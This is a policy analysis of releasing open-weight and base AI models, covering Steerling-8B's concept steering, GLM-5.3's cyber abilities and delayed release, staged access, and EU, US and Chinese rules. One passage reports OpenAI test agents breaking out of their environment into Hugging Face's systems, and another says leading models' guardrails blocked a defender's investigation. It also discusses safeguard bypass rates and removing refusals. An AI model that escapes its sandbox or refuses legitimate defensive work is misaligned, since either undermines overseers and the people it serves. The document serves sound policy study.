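For now, releasing the base of a model whose post-trained weights are already public seems to give attackers little extra. Publishing a base on its own is a much bigger step, because the base already contains most of a model's knowledge. Steerling-8B's base scored 46.4% on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, and the instruction-tuned version scored 44.6%, though Guide Labs used different scoring methods for the two. A developer that publishes the base but keeps the instruction-tuned version on its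 own servers does little to limit what a competent attacker could get from the base.

### When an old base learns new skills

Post-training added much more to Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2 came out. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the announcement, reports that Z.AI said both models used the same base and every gain came from post-training.

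| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws, 869 tasks) | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitBench (attacking hardened software) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Artificial Analysis index (general ability) | 53 | 60 |

Z.AI deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model's score for exploiting them also more than doubled, which the company had not intended.

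A base model's score on release day shows what people can do with it using current methods, but later methods may get more out of it. This makes it hard to decide on that day whether to approve the release. For example, a rule against publishing any model that can solve at least 10% of ExploitGym would have allowed GLM-5.2 in June, when it solved 3.3%. The same rule would have blocked it in August, when the same base with new post-training solved 12.1%, but by then anyone could have had a copy of the weights.

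But the gain required more practice environments than Z.AI's staff could build, so the company used AI agents to make them and separate graders to check that each task was solvable. Few criminal groups could do that now, although it will get easier as developers publish their methods and environments.

It is also unclear whether an outsider would need the base. Z.AI said only that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, while The Batch describes GLM-5.3 as a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2. If further training works about as well on a finished model, the public weights of GLM-5.2 were already enough, and withholding the base would have delayed others very little. The lesson about later gains applies to releases of both base and finished models.

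Arcee AI's model is a second example, with weaker evidence. The company first published a lightly post-trained chat model and later *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, a reasoning model from the same pretraining run. The reasoning model scored 98.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but Arcee's announcement of the chat model included no score on that test, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Later improvements to a base model matter less for its marginal risk than for its absolute ability, because an attacker has a reason to improve an old base only if the result will beat whatever else is available to download. GLM-5.2's base could still support a leading open-weight model two months after release, but probably not after two years, however much post-training had improved.

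A reviewer can allow for some of this by testing the base after the developer's best post-training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then leaving a margin. If recent post-training has raised similar bases' scores as much as fourfold, the reviewer could require a score no higher than a quarter of the limit. Under the hypothetical 10% rule, that margin would have blocked the release of GLM-5.2 in June. The multiple is a guess, and a large multiple would also block many harmless models, so it makes sense to use this margin only for the most dangerous abilities.

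Better documentation would help outsiders guess how much dangerous ability someone could draw out of a base model. A base trained on a lot of security research probably has more hacking ability to draw out than one that wasn't, but outsiders can rarely tell which kind they have. Islam and Zaman found that the documentation for all 41 releases they examined listed the training stages, but none of the 27 open-weight releases met the standard for describing the mix of subjects in the pretraining data. Developers should also say when two models share a base, as Z.AI did, because a dangerous result from one is then evidence about the other. Developers can't recall weights they have already released, but they can use this evidence to warn defenders and plan the next release.

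For Steerling-8B, a small margin would be enough. Its instruction-tuned version averages 33.6% on Guide Labs' six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. Guide Labs tuned it only on example answers, without reinforcement learning, so someone else could probably improve that score, but they would get better results by starting from a stronger base.

### Labelled concepts without refusals

Adding labelled concepts and steering makes a base more valuable to researchers and somewhat riskier for careless users, while changing little for skilled attackers.

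Researchers can compare an ordinary model's behaviour before and after post-training. They could also see which named concepts in Steerling-8B had become more active, but only if Guide Labs published both the base and post-trained weights. Publishing both versions of such a model is therefore more useful than publishing either alone.

Steering is mostly a convenience for attackers, because a plain prompt directs the base model about as well on average, and the model already answers most harmful requests. Base models are hard to direct because they continue a text instead of following instructions in it. In Guide Labs' demonstration, the unsteered model continued a list headed "Things to know before you start" with advice about installing games on a Mac. The company then steered the same opening towards five other subjects. Somebody could steer the model towards a dangerous subject in the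 same way, with no training and no clever prompt.

Guide Labs couldn't have avoided this by publishing a checkpoint trained without steering exercises, because that checkpoint would have been almost as easy to steer. The main difference would have been worse text. Madsen and colleagues ran the same 10-billion-token training phase twice, once with the exercises and once without. When steered, the version trained with the exercises had a concept score of 1.244 out of 2 and a text quality score of 1.139, compared with 1.208 and 0.989 for the other version.

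The greater danger is that people will mistake the controls for safety training. In its announcement of Clarity, Guide Labs recommends suppressing concepts to align a product without training. A small business could reasonably conclude that the base model is ready for its customers. But many harmful prompts still succeeded in Guide Labs' own test, and the controls are off by default when the model is downloaded.

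Guide Labs could reduce this danger by having the public software suppress a tested set of harmful concepts by default. An attacker would turn this off, but many people never change the default settings. The company would first have to show that suppressing the concepts doesn't worsen answers to harmless questions. It would also need to publish a list of them, so that a hospital or a chemistry teacher could see which concepts were suppressed and turn the relevant ones back on.

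## Choosing between full, staged and withheld release

Once a developer has picked a checkpoint, it can publish the weights immediately, keep them on its own servers permanently, or widen access in steps and stop at any step. Thinking Machines recommends widening access in steps and stresses that this needn't end with making the weights downloadable, because the developer should use what it learns at each step to decide whether to take another.

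### The stages of access

| Stage | Control the developer keeps | What outsiders can do with a concept module |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Chooses the people and can end their access | Whatever the developer switches on for them |
| Monitored API | Filters and logs requests, closes accounts | Read and steer the concepts that the interface offers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, and can inspect training data | Also check how further training affects the labels, if the service reports concept activations |
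| Research access to internals | Holds the weights and chooses the researchers | Nearly everything a download allows, on the developer's machines |
| Gated download | Has a list of names and their signed promises | Everything |
| Open weights | Has a licence | Everything |

A developer usually releases a model first to testers it has chosen. They find out what experts can do with the model, ideally with its refusals removed, and can use it to look for weaknesses in other people's systems before attackers do. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trusted security teams in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Before opening a monitored API, a developer mainly needs evidence that its filters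 withstand testers trying to bypass them. The model may still be dangerous without those filters, but the developer can keep adjusting them.

A public API shows the developer what ordinary users do with the model and how often they attempt something harmful. If the model is steerable, users have to select a concept to amplify it, so the log records a request they could have disguised in a prompt. The developer could also refuse to amplify certain concepts, but this would only stop people who use the controls, since a prompt can raise the same subject. Guide Labs' Clarity platform is at roughly this stage, though only for invited users. A developer is ready to add fine-tuning when it can reliably spot harmful training data and has tested what customers could do with the data it misses.

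Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker. Customers bring their own data and training methods, while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access. The company accepts that fine-tuning lets people do more harm than an ordinary API does. But fine-tuning also helps defenders. For example, the winners of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, an American contest in automated security, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

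Research access to internals goes to far fewer people, so it requires evidence about those people and about whether they could copy the weights off the server. Researchers at this stage can show that a safeguard fails and explain why. Thinking Machines credits studies of open weights with the discovery that changing a single direction in a model's hidden state can remove its refusals. This is also the first stage at which researchers could test a concept module as fully as they could with downloaded weights. They could turn off Steerling-8B's residual without changing any concept, delete the module, or amplify a concept at any layer. But the company would still decide which experiments to allow.

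With a gated download, people give their names and accept terms before they receive the file. The developer learns who wants the model and how it behaves on other people's hardware, but loses most of its control over the model. A limited release can quickly become a public one, as happened when Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022. Terms of use are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although their licences forbade it. A developer should therefore require the same evidence for a gated download as for publication. Thinking Machines doesn't include gated downloads in its proposal.

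That evidence is a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, with a margin for better post-training later.

### What hosted use can't show

Months of safe use on a company's servers are limited evidence for publishing a model, because much of that evidence concerns protections that disappear on release. If 400 users of a hosted model ask for working cyberattacks and the filters stop 380 of them, only 20 get help, but all 400 could get it after the model is published.

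Even 400 is probably too low. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues against restricting access to AI for cybersecurity. He points out that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. This also means that a log showing little misuse is weak evidence for release, since the serious attackers may be elsewhere. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2019, when it looked for misuse of GPT-2 on public forums.

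Some findings from the hosted stages still apply after the weights are released. A copy with its refusals trained out behaves the same on anyone's computer, and a software flaw that a defender has fixed stays fixed. The joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was useful in this way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, before the weights were public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 attack tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. AISI still planned to test Kimi K3 again once it could download the weights.

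Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step, how to treat uncertainty, what should make a developer pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. These gaps are serious because outsiders can't distinguish a staged release from an ordinary launch that has been delayed unless the developer says beforehand what result would stop the next step.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

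Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Baptista and Chen note that Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos.

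Selected security partners had access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's Chinese name, lists among them researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Paying customers could also use the model while the weights were still due, through options that included subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Z.ai therefore combined vetted testing with commercial access during the delay, and withheld only the ability to run and modify the model privately.

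The weights appeared on 25 August, three days ahead of the deadline, according to noze, making the delay 11 days. By then, Z.ai had also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version less than half the size, under the permissive MIT licence. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking ability, the effective delay was shorter.

Z.ai set one unusual condition on the larger model. Any company that hosts models for others and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the biggest cloud companies, which could most easily undercut its own paid service. Everyone else can modify and sell the model freely. By 2 September, people had downloaded the larger model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times. Z.ai had acknowledged at launch that it wouldn't be able to control what people did with the weights.

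In a report Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found that attackers using simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber abilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

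Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used its own product as the comparison, so independent evidence is important. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security company Irregular had run the model through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Both findings support Anthropic's view of GLM-5.3's capabilities, but not its figures on safeguards.

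Those figures also matter less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Even if Z.ai's safeguards had stopped every attack in Anthropic's test, someone could still have removed them by fine-tuning. Better safeguards would mainly have stopped people who can write a clever prompt but can't fine-tune a 753-billion-parameter model, at least until someone else shared a modified copy.

### Whether the delay changed anything

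Z.ai said it wanted the time to strengthen its controls, so the safeguards are the first place to look for an effect. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found in July that the previous model's safeguards allowed it to help AI agents develop exploits. Anthropic's September results suggest that GLM-5.3 wasn't much stricter, but CAISI and Anthropic used different tests. A proper check would give the same requests to the 14 August version of the model and to the released weights, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

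The delay may have helped defenders more. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, over 1,000 of them serious. However, Axios reports that Z.ai's disclosure site already listed more than 2,400 flaws on launch day, and credits them to the company's GLM models in general. The company and its partners had therefore found nearly all of the flaws before the delay began. The 11 days could have provided time to write and install fixes. Z.ai could show this by publishing how many of the flaws had fixes on 14 August and on 25 August.

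Eleven days is short for that kind of work. A fix also has to reach users, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment with published Firefox fixes. The attacks worked on six recent releases, and an attacker could have read the files and stolen the passwords of someone who merely loaded the attacker's web page. A burst of fixes just before the weights come out could therefore help attackers, unless users get the updates first.

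Most of the defenders' head start came from sources other than Z.ai's delay. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, about four and a half months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, a gap more than 16 times as long as Z.ai's delay.

An effect on actual attacks is even harder to find. Nathan Lambert wrote in early autumn that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the weights came out, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.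 The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders using AI to find flaws would also produce them. If GLM-5.3 did contribute to attacks in October, releasing it on 14 August would probably have made little difference to them.

There is no good evidence that the delay had a measurable effect. It may still matter as a precedent, since a company that competes by publishing its models treated hacking ability as a reason to wait. But the announcements gave a release date without naming a test result that would have postponed it, whereas Thinking Machines' proposal would make release depend on such a result.

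### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute over a general rule began a few weeks before GLM-5.3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to Kimi K3, which approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models, and on 24 July technology companies released a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. More than 50 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026).

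The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later disputed both safety claims.

Saxe argues the second claim more fully. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes a more political case. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin wants the United States to build safer ones so that China doesn't end up supplying everybody.

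Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta publishes its own models. Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that they joined over the weekend although their business, like Anthropic's, still depends on closed models. Only days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models. Three weeks after signing, when GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with nearly the best cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company can consistently oppose government restrictions and still think a particular model too dangerous to publish, so OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of which models it thinks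 developers should release.

Anthropic declined to sign. In the company's 27 July statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the ban would be unlikely to cover criminals and hostile states. Anthropic instead wants limits on chip sales to China, a crackdown on companies that train models on a rival's outputs at industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

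Amodei thinks the letter's claims about safety are at least as likely to be wrong as right, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. This is a good objection to using the same default for every kind of danger. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, so Saxe may be right about cybersecurity and Amodei about viruses.

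Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American companies from competition but says this was never the aim. The testing proposal would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, which answers the criticism for a company like Guide Labs. It doesn't fully answer the criticism for Z.ai or Meta, because Anthropic can keep a model that fails the test behind filters, while a developer of open weights can't.

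### Who has to show what

The letter and Anthropic's statement are mostly about what governments should do. Thinking Machines proposes that developers choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. As in Tse and colleagues' framework, a model that is too risky now may become acceptable once defenders have prepared.

The rule also suits Thinking Machines' business. The company earns money from Tinker, so it benefits when people want to customise models, and hosted fine-tuning is one of the stages it recommends. The stage may still be a good idea, but because the company has a financial interest in it, someone else should judge when a model is ready to leave it.

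Özcan and colleagues take a stricter position. They would release the weights of an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and they warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. They work for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, which doesn't sell models. Their strongest reason is that a developer that waits too long can still publish the weights later, but one that publishes too early can't withdraw them.

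Delaying a release also carries risk, because a defender who depends on closed models can lose access to help in an emergency. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke out of their environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping.

Read strictly, the rule would also block nearly every highly capable model, since no safeguard yet survives determined tampering. Özcan and colleagues might accept that result for now, since they want investment in better safeguards and in society's preparedness. They also raise a harder problem, which is that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous. If only the careful developers follow the rule, they lose customers and researchers and the risk still arrives a few months later, so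 the rule would work much better as a shared standard.

Withholding models also lets a few companies decide who may use them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Thinking Machines shares the concern. Misuse tests can't resolve this concern, because a company could run its model very safely and still have too much power over everyone who depends on it.

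Amodei also worries about concentrated power, mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. On this view, it does not matter whether such a government's models are open, and the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army and security services. Publishing other models would do little about that, but it could still limit the power of private companies.

How much releasing weights limits the leading companies depends on who can run the models. Few people own enough hardware for GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters, which may be why Flash had almost five times as many downloads. More people can run a small model such as Steerling-8B, but it does less to reduce their dependence on the leading companies because it can't replace those companies' products.

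### The rules applied to a steerable base model

| Position | Steerling-8B | A frontier model with a concept module |
|---|---|---|
| July letter: governments shouldn't restrict open weights | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| Anthropic: test every sufficiently capable model | Too weak to need the test | Test first, then decide |
| Thinking Machines: the most open option the evidence supports | Publish after modest testing | Start with vetted users, then a hosted service |
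| Özcan and colleagues: credible evidence that risks can be mitigated | Probably outside the rule, which concerns advanced models | Withhold until that evidence exists |
| Concern about concentrated power | Publish, with a small benefit | A strong reason to publish, to weigh against misuse |

Every position allows Guide Labs to publish Steerling-8B, although it is a base model that was never trained to refuse. The positions differ on strong models. Removing the concept module from the frontier model wouldn't change any entry in the table, because each position depends on what the model can do, what protections survive, or who holds power.

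None of these parties treats built-in transparency as a reason for wider release. Thinking Machines comes closest in saying that open weights make a developer's choices inspectable and revisable, but it presents this as a benefit of publishing any model. Amodei does think a model's design could matter, and mentions modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But that method removes dangerous knowledge, whereas Steerling-8B's module only labels it.

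Transparency could tip a close decision toward release, because researchers learn more from a model with reliable labels. Labels might also help testers gather evidence faster in the early stages, for instance by showing which concepts are active when the model gives dangerous help.

Researchers could get most of the benefit of a transparent model through access to its internals, without the developer publishing the weights. Transparency is therefore a better argument for early and generous research access than for publication. A frontier developer that wants to publish the weights would still have to show that the model is acceptable with its controls switched off.

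Guide Labs published the weights first and opened its hosted platform months later. With a model this weak, the order probably did little harm. The developer of a much stronger model should start with the hosted platform, where it can see which concepts people try to amplify and can still refuse their requests.

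## Meeting legal duties and following the model after release

A developer who publishes weights may have legal duties, and whether they apply often depends on how much computing power went into training. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Steerling-8B, this gives:

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.35 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

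| Rule, as of December 2026 | Threshold | Steerling-8B as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup> | 65% |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.65% |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.065% |

Steerling-8B is far below the thresholds meant for the most powerful models, but close enough to the EU's lowest threshold that the details matter.

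### Is Steerling-8B a general-purpose model?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had earlier proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Steerling-8B would have been well over that. Offering a model as a free download in the EU counts as placing it on the market.

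A model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough and competent at many tasks. Steerling-8B can continue a text on almost any subject, but less well than older models of its size, and it doesn't follow instructions. Guide Labs therefore has a good but not conclusive argument that the duties don't apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

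The estimate of 6.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations may also be too low. Developers have to count the computing power they use to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Guide Labs would need to have used another 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to reach the threshold. Labelling the corpus with concepts may or may not count, but it probably didn't use that many. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model labelling 1.5 trillion tokens would have needed nearly 12 billion parameters, more than Steerling-8B has, to use 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

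A successor could cross the line easily. Training a model of the same size on 2.1 trillion tokens would be enough.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act excuses some open-source providers from part of the paperwork.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | With the open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
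| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model, and the developer can't make money from access. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that offering a free licence alongside a paid commercial one counts as making money. So does collecting personal data from people who download the model, unless the developer uses it only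 for security. A developer could therefore ask for names before a download and keep the exemption if it used them only to investigate abuse, but it would lose the exemption if it passed them to its sales team.

Steerling-8B meets the first condition but probably not the second, because Guide Labs offers the weights only for research and evaluation. If a regulator classified it as a general-purpose model, Guide Labs would have all five duties in the first column. Cautious licence terms can therefore give a small developer more paperwork than permissive ones.

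These duties would have applied from release in February 2026. Only providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10<sup>23</sup> as the guideline for general-purpose models.

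Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office, which exercises these powers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). A small company with a weak model is unlikely to be its first target.

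### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a published model takes on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Steerling-8B, a third is about 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or training on 450 billion tokens, three times as much text as Guide Labs used in its final training phase. Adding that to the original training would bring the total to 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, still below the guideline for general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeded the one-third threshold would have to document only the changes and the new training data.

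This rule protects clinics and universities that adapt a model, but people who remove safeguards also stay far below the threshold. The threshold measures effort, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous a change is. O'Brien and colleagues trained dangerous knowledge back into their filtered models with about 300 million tokens, around 0.05% of the 550 billion used in pretraining.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that a developer's own later training never creates a new model under the EU rules. The one-third rule applies only when someone else trains the model further. If Guide Labs published its instruction-tuned version, the EU would treat it as a later stage of the same model and add the extra training to the model's total training compute.

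A developer can also try to stay out of the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the developer clearly excludes use there and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It then takes on the duties, even though it didn't train the model and may not know what data went into it.

Companies that build products have separate duties, whatever the size of the model. They must make clear to users that a chatbot is AI, and they must mark AI-generated text and images so that software can recognise them. Systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to add these marks, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new EU powers. Marking works when a company runs the model, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run open weights themselves can remove any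 marking built into them.

### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law defines deployment to include letting other people modify or copy a model, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on companies above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Guide Labs would need to use about 1,500 times as much computing power in training to come under either law.

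These laws could affect a large company that built a concept module into a frontier model. The company would have to explain publicly how it manages catastrophic risks, but it could still publish the weights.

After an executive order on 2 June 2026, federal officials instead drew up a voluntary framework for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. Citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt open-weight models. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

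The reported exemption would spare small developers an unnecessary burden. But it would also exempt capable open-weight models, for which testing before release is most valuable because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would separate these cases better than one based on how its developer distributes it.

The US government has also considered measures specifically against Chinese developers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had not added any of these developers to the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models' abilities. American companies need a licence to export to organisations on that list. An article in Lawfare described talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions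 were "on the table". Host liability could make a model harder to find or rent in the United States, but it wouldn't affect copies on people's own machines.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a licence before something crosses a border or reaches a foreign customer. They can stop a company from providing a service, as Anthropic found in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to access Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Nobody could switch off a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

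An American rule from January 2025 tried to directly control the export of weights from certain closed models, but it excluded published weights. The LessWrong essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* considers this exclusion self-defeating because a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they apply at the right chokepoints, most obviously hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore,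 because buyers might divert them.

Hardware controls could make it harder to run or fine-tune a very large model like GLM-5.3, but they can't do much about Steerling-8B, which runs on a gaming graphics card. They also restrict harmful and harmless work alike, so a hospital and a criminal group in the same country face the same restriction.

### China's position

China's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Earlier versions were non-binding recommendations. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee that published the first version in 2024, wants open-source developers and communities to work together on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. A careful developer would cover similar points in a model card and licence, which are also hard to enforce once a stranger has the weights.

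The Chinese government can stop a release without a published threshold. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it could use legal or other means to prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights, so it must have considered releasing models such as Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. President Xi Jinping encouraged openness in a July speech but called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks officials haven't decided how to balance the two. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change their minds than fear of dissidents, because China already monitors its internet closely.

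China has much more detailed rules for companies that host generative AI services within the country. Chinese regulation is more likely to affect a foreign developer like Guide Labs if a company hosts its model there than if the developer only posts the weights online.

### No credit for interpretability

None of the published rules reduces a developer's duties for making a model interpretable. The first version of China's framework encouraged developers to make their systems easier to explain, but attached no benefit to doing so. The EU's exemption depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, while whether the American state laws apply depends on computing power and revenue.

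The rules don't put base models in a separate category. The developer of a base model above a training-compute threshold has the same duties as the developer of a chatbot above it, even though the base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Post-training can push a base model over the threshold, because the EU and California count the computing power used in both pretraining and post-training. A little extra computing power can make a base model much more dangerous, so the total may not reflect the added danger.

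It makes sense for rules about misuse to give no credit for interpretability, because a person who downloads Steerling-8B can ignore its concept controls. The case for credit is stronger in rules about documentation, because concept labels could help a developer show, for example, how much of its training text concerns medicine or religion, which a list of websites wouldn't reveal. Regulators would still need to know where the text came from, and an independent reviewer would need to check the labels.

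### Steerling's licence

A licence lets a developer set conditions even where the law sets none. Steerling's code is released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. In the documentation for the first software release, a table of model details listed the licence only as "Apache 2.0", but a later paragraph limited the weights to research and evaluation. Guide Labs asked people interested in commercial use to contact it. A business that read only the table might reasonably think it could sell a product built on the weights.

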